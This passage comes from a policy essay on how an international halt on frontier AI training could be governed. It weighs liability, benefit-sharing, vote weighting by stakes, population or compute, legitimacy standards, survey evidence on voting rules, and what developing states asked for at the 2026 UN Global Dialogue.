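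The money would be hard to collect. The UN General Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe created one in 2023. A register can preserve claims against a state with a veto, but it cannot make that state pay, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. One way would be to charge for the risk in advance. At an estimated risk of 10 percent, the United States would pay 40 before training resumed, which is more than its gain of 30. But someone would have to estimate the risk, and governments that disagreed about resuming would probably disagree about the estimate too.

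The same work also proposes sharing the gains from resuming. If the five parties pooled half of their gains and divided the pool equally, the highest risk the United States would accept would fall from 30 to 19 percent, and the European Union's would rise from 2 to 5 percent. If they pooled all of their gains, each party would gain 8 and would vote to resume at any risk below 8 percent, which matches the common interest.

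The parties would need to agree on how to share the benefits before they knew who would win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, since a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20 percent chance of all of it. That reasoning is most persuasive to a government that doubts it will win. In the payoff example, full sharing would reduce the United States' payoff from 30 to 8, so an American government confident in its lead would probably refuse.

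## Who should have a vote: affected interests and capability

Conflicts of interest are a reason not to let the main beneficiaries decide alone, but they don't determine who else should vote. Under the affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If uncontrolled AI could kill people anywhere, every state could use the principle to claim a vote on lifting the halt, even if it owns no advanced chips.

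### Who counts as affected

The affected-interests principle is hard to turn into a list of voters because the people a decision affects depend on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote. They also depend on the question, so whoever wrote the question would also choose the voters. For example, a proposal to allow slightly larger training runs for medical models might affect some companies and patients, while a proposal to repeal the halt could affect everyone.

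In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the political philosopher Robert Goodin restates a solution he proposed in 2007, which is to give a vote to everyone whose interests would probably be at stake in "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The list of voters would no longer change with the question, but it would be enormous. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, in an ideal world, everybody would vote on everything. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

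Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake would vote at random and not affect the result. This is doubtful for a vote on lifting a halt, since a government that wanted it lifted could pay states with little at stake for their votes.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of determining which group should decide a given matter. The objection has little force against a vote to repeal the halt, which could affect everyone. It matters more for the technical annex, because it would be impractical for every state to vote on each small adjustment. Drafters could let officials make small changes until the ceiling had doubled, and then require a full vote.

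The principle also extends to people who are not yet born and cannot vote. Goodin suggests that guardians could represent them, as they do young children, and thinks this would work well enough for the near future. But a guardian would face the same dispute over the halt as everyone else, because future people would lose everything if humanity died out but would also lose some benefits if a needless halt delayed useful technology.

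### Power in proportion to stakes

Goodin's principle determines who should vote but not how much each vote should count. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that power should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is the difference the decision would make to their interests, and strong feelings do not increase it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a national election.

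Their voting rule gives person i, in a choice between options x and y, this weight:

Weight of person i = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ measures how well an option serves the person's interests, and f can give extra importance to gains and losses for the worse off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher total of f(I), because the winning side's weights add up to its gains and the losing side's weights add up to its losses.

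The payoff example from the discussion of conflicts of interest illustrates the rule. Resuming would bring the five parties gains of 30, 6, 2, 1.2 and 0.8, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If f leaves interests unchanged, a party's stake is the difference between its gain and its expected loss.

| Party | Stake at 7 percent risk | Vote | Stake at 20 percent risk | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
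| United States | 23 | Resume | 10 | Resume |
| China | 1 | Halt | 14 | Halt |
| European Union | 5 | Halt | 18 | Halt |
| Gulf states | 5.8 | Halt | 18.8 | Halt |
| All others | 6.2 | Halt | 19.2 | Halt |

Resuming wins by 23 to 18 at a risk of 7 percent, and the halt wins by 70 to 10 at 20 percent. Both results match the common interest. Neither compute weights nor one vote per party matched it at both levels of risk.

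The United States would have 56 percent of the votes at the lower risk estimate and 12.5 percent at the higher one. The parties would have to agree on the risk before they could set the weights, but the risk is what they would be arguing about. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer a similar objection by pointing out that people can know the size of a stake without knowing how its holder will vote. That is often true of local decisions, but in a decision to lift the halt, the estimated risk determines both the size of a party's stake and how it will vote.

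Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to vote weights rather than power indices, partly because the difference is small in large electorates. Ignoring the difference would be unsafe among five unequal parties, where a party can have votes but no power to affect the outcome.

### Equal lives and unequal votes

A rougher version of the principle avoids some of this difficulty. If resumption could kill everyone, each person has a life at stake, so each should have about the same influence. The table compares this standard with two voting rules, using the five-party example with "all others" counted as 150 separate states. The population figures are rounded.

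| Party | Votes by compute (percent) | Share of world population (percent) | One vote per member (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 4 | 0.6 |
| China | 15 | 17 | 0.6 |
| European Union | 5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gulf states | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 150 other states | 2 | 72 | 97.4 |

Allocating votes by compute would give an American more than 600 times the weight of an average person in the 150 other states. Giving each state an equal vote would also weight people very unequally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan would count for more than 100,000 times as much as an Indian. A small state can justly object that compute weights count people unequally, but that argument does not entitle it to an equal vote.

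Even this equality depends on counting lives rather than well-being. Suppose one person's well-being is 100, another's is 4, and death reduces both to zero. Even if f is the square root, which favours the worse off, the first person's stake is 10 and the second's is 2. A treaty that gave rich people more votes because they had better lives to lose would be hard to defend. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave the measure of interests to a theory of justice, and such a theory could count the two deaths equally.

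Stakes would also be less equal if the main danger were unemployment or military domination, or if resuming AI development would soon produce treatments for diseases that mostly kill people in poor countries. In that last case, a poor country might have more reason than a rich one to vote for resumption.

Votes in proportion to population would go to governments, some of which do not represent their people. This weighting is also politically hopeless, because the United States would have 4 percent of the votes and could block a decision only if the threshold were above 96 percent.

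### Why capability might earn extra votes

Frontier states can offer several reasons for having more votes than their populations justify. If a reason would no longer hold once the state had promised to join and obey the halt under any voting rule, that reason shows that the state is able to demand extra votes, but not that it deserves them.

The need for compliance is a strong practical reason to give states with many chips influence, but it does not give them a fair claim to votes. These states can break a halt, so the other parties need to keep them satisfied. But if the ability to break a rule created a fair claim to votes, a state could strengthen its claim by becoming more dangerous.

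The need for compliance also doesn't explain a veto over lifting the halt, because a decision to lift it doesn't require the states that voted no to do anything. The veto is more a way to get the United States and China to join.

The costs of the halt, such as chip owners' lost profits, give frontier states a better claim to extra votes. These losses are part of a state's stake and would remain even if the state promised to comply, so they count under proportionality. But money can compensate for lost profits, and a modest payment might be fairer than extra votes on a risk to everyone's life. States without frontier AI would also lose out if the halt delayed technology they needed.

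A state's expertise is a reason to listen to it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that experts should gain influence by persuading others during discussion, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. They allow an exception when all voters want the same thing and differ only in how much they know. States facing a shared risk of extinction are close to that case.

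Mathematicians have worked out the best weights for the exception. Suppose voters judge independently, the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and both mistakes are equally bad. A voter who is right with probability p should then have a weight proportional to:

ln(p / (1 − p))

A state that is right 80 percent of the time would get about 3.4 times the weight of one that is right 60 percent of the time. Four of the less reliable states could still outvote it, with a combined weight of 1.62 against its 1.39. Weights based on compute would be far more unequal, and the number of chips a state has is a poor measure of its judgment about safety. Frontier states would also gain privately from lifting the halt, so the voters would not all want the same thing.

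Responsibility for creating the danger gives frontier states duties, such as paying for inspections, rather than extra votes. Few people would give a polluter more say over pollution limits because it polluted more. Responsibility for carrying out enforcement gives the United States and China a fair claim to control how their own inspectors and armed forces are used, but not to decide when other countries must accept the risks of training.

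The capability of the United States and China is a strong reason to grant them the veto they will insist on, but a weaker reason to think the veto fair. A state without frontier AI could accept the veto to get a halt while denying that frontier states have earned that power.

### A test of legitimacy

An agreement can deserve support without being fully fair. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule and sets a lower standard for it than for justice. If states supported only perfectly just institutions, they would lose the benefits of imperfect ones and have little chance to improve them.

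Buchanan and Keohane's standard has three parts. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution. The institution should not persistently violate basic human rights, should do better than any feasible alternative, and should act according to its own procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to check its conduct and challenge the terms of its accountability. They allow some flexibility in the second part when the alternatives are bad enough.

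This section looks at the main voting rules from the position of Ghana, a democracy without frontier AI. Ghana's signature alone would be weak evidence that it had freely agreed to a rule. Buchanan and Keohane note that a weak state's participation in the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary, because staying out is so costly. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) treats states' freedom to decline international agreements as an advantage when their stakes differ, but staying out of a halt would not protect Ghana from other countries' AI.

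Weighting votes by compute does worst on this standard. Buchanan and Keohane object that the World Bank has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that it considers the people its rules affect. A body that used compute weights would likewise answer to the biggest chip owners. In the five-party example, the United States could lift the halt alone at any threshold up to 75 percent, so Ghana would benefit from the halt only as long as the United States wanted it.

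Reserved seats give countries better access to information. Ghana might win an elected seat, or its region's designated one, and could then question inspectors and see evidence before a vote. But the rules for allocating these seats are hard to revise. A board that decides which countries count as technologically advanced can protect its own members, and the enlargement of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board agreed in 1999 has still not taken effect.

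Dual-key consent is easiest to defend by its results. Buchanan and Keohane observe that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting within an institution than from the same states acting outside it. If the only alternative is no halt, Ghana has a strong reason to accept the two vetoes. But if Washington and Beijing would also have accepted a majority vote by the other parties, a better alternative was feasible, and the case for leaving Ghana out is much weaker. Ghana cannot easily tell which is true, and Washington and Beijing both have a reason to exaggerate what they would refuse.

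This standard gives weight to the consent of democracies, so requiring China's consent adds little legitimacy by it. Requiring it could still make the halt more effective.

The treaty articles in MIRI's draft do not contain the conditions for lifting the halt, so if the council lifted it early, Ghana also could not accuse the council of breaking its own rules.

Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to improve as outsiders criticise them. This is sensible for trade or lending, where a bad policy can be corrected later. A decision to resume AI development might be impossible to correct, so Ghana would need the evidence and the chance to object before the vote. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They accept some secrecy, but say that those who want it must justify it. Some would be reasonable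 here, for example to protect algorithms that could help a state cheat.

### Whether unequal votes reduce public support

People's beliefs about an institution's right to rule are a separate matter, which researchers have tested with survey experiments. In *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in Argentina, Turkey and China in 2019 about their countries' dealings with the IMF. Some respondents read that rich countries hold significantly more power there than developing ones, others read that recent reforms had shifted power toward developing countries, and a control group read neither.

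The table shows differences in average support after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and political affiliation. The support scale ran from 1 to 5 in Argentina and Turkey and from 0 to 10 in China.

| Country | Respondents | Reform message compared with inequality message | Reform message compared with control | Inequality message compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,693 | +0.16 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
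| Turkey | 1,626 | +0.17 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| China | 1,568 | +0.36 | +0.28 | −0.08 |

The differences in the first comparison are about 4 percent of the scale and are statistically significant in all three countries, though Argentina's is significant only with the adjustment. None of the differences in the last column is significant, so the experiment does not show that reminding people of unequal votes reduces their support. Many respondents may already have assumed that rich countries dominated the IMF.

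News of reform seemed to work mainly by making the IMF look fairer, rather than by making people expect better loan terms. This suggests that giving weaker states a larger share of the vote on lifting a halt might gain some public support, though probably not much, even if it rarely changed a decision.

People also judge voting rules by what their own country would gain. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN that differed in nine features. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the 7,610 people surveyed in 2019 did not, on average, favour abolishing vetoes outright. People in the three countries with a veto tended to support keeping it, while people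 in the other three disliked the present arrangement. Both groups supported giving vetoes to other major countries.

That last result is a problem for dual-key consent, because the public may accept vetoes in principle and still object to giving them to only two states. Giving every major country a veto, however, would make deadlock much more likely. The least popular option in all six countries was to make UN decisions binding only on states that accepted them.

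A more equal voting rule could also lose support in the states that now dominate. *At What Cost?* (Brutger and Clark 2021) reports a survey of about 1,875 American adults on funding the UN or the World Bank. Support for funding rose among conservatives and fell among liberals when they were told that the United States had great influence, apparently because liberals considered such influence unfair. An American president might therefore win conservative voters' support for a halt more easily if the treaty included an American veto.

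Voting rules are only one influence on public opinion. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) covers seven international organisations and uses surveys from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. It finds that information about both an organisation's procedures and its performance changes people's beliefs about its legitimacy. A halt that visibly worked might earn support despite unequal votes, but its success would be hard to see if it consisted of preventing a catastrophe.

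These survey experiments measure citizens' opinions, so they do not test the plausible argument that states comply less when they have few votes. A government that defies a halt risks sanctions or worse, while a citizen risks nothing by saying they dislike the IMF's voting rules.

### What states without frontier AI asked for in 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, provides better evidence of what governments want. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum with all 193 member states at the same table, though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries. The co-chair from El Salvador said many states were "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening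 of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Dialogue hosts discussion, and a separate scientific panel supplies evidence. Neither can lift a halt, so there was no vote on that decision for governments to request.

The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a statement delivered by Uruguay (Group of 77, 2026). It argued that governance could not succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shaped it. The group mainly asked for lasting help with building institutions and skills, voluntary financing, technology transfer, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It wanted all countries to take part meaningfully but did not ask for a particular voting rule.

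The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), saying that discussions would be legitimate only if the Global South had an "equal voice". It also asked for a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, and a substantive role for developing countries in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. The last request comes closest to asking for a say over lifting a halt, because whoever designs the safety tests influences what counts as safe enough.

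An "equal voice" could mean an equal vote, or only an equal chance to speak and be heard. Developing countries' earlier disputes over the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board and the IMF's quotas suggest that many governments would want an equal vote.

African participants at an earlier dialogue described inclusion as existential and rejected passive dependency, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). CADE (2026) reports that civil society groups from the Global South have proposed a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility with a network of research centres. It would give researchers in developing countries access to compute they could not afford alone.

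These requests are for more AI capacity, and nobody made them with a halt in mind. They could conflict with one if new data centres added to the chips that inspectors had to monitor. China aligns itself with the Group of 77 and shares its concern about American dominance, but under dual-key consent China would hold one of the two vetoes, while the group's members would have none.

### What might win their consent

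A vote would give weaker states the most protection, mainly as a group. Suppose resumption requires consent from the United States, China, and a majority of the other 152 parties in the example. If everyone votes at random, each of the 152 has about a 6.5 percent chance of deciding the group's vote. Because both frontier states must also agree, its chance of deciding the final result is about 1.6 percent, compared with zero under dual-key consent alone.

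The United States and China would keep their vetoes but give up the right to lift the halt by themselves. They might accept this if they expected most other states to want AI's benefits, or if they thought a broader agreement would be easier to enforce. Those reasons may not be enough for a government that fears a long delay.

A say without a vote is easier to obtain than a vote, though Ghana and Tunisia accepted non-voting roles at the atomic agency only as a stopgap. For a halt, non-voting seats would probably be most useful on the body that designs and reviews safety tests, where experts from developing countries could influence the evidence before the frontier governments committed themselves publicly.

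Shared benefits most closely match what governments asked for in Geneva. But if poorer states receive money or AI services only after training resumes, they have a reason to vote for resuming even when it is dangerous. It would be better to provide the benefits during the halt, for example by giving those states access to existing models and computing time in monitored facilities. This would not require placing new chips in many countries, but it would leave users dependent on foreign suppliers, a dependence the South Centre wants to avoid. Regional facilities under inspection might be an acceptable compromise.

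A right to demand reasons would not take any votes from the frontier states. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from domestic administrative law, under which officials publish a proposal and invite comments before they decide. A halt treaty could require the United States and China to publish their safety evidence 90 days before lifting the halt, accept objections from any party, and answer them in writing. To make this procedure mandatory, the treaty could make resumption unlawful until they had completed it.

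The two governments could still give poor answers and resume training. But publishing the answers would let scientists elsewhere find mistakes, and citizens in both countries could ask why their government had ignored those mistakes. States without frontier AI have good reason to seek a group vote first. If the frontier powers refuse, those states should at least insist on receiving the reasons before training resumes, while an objection could still change the decision.
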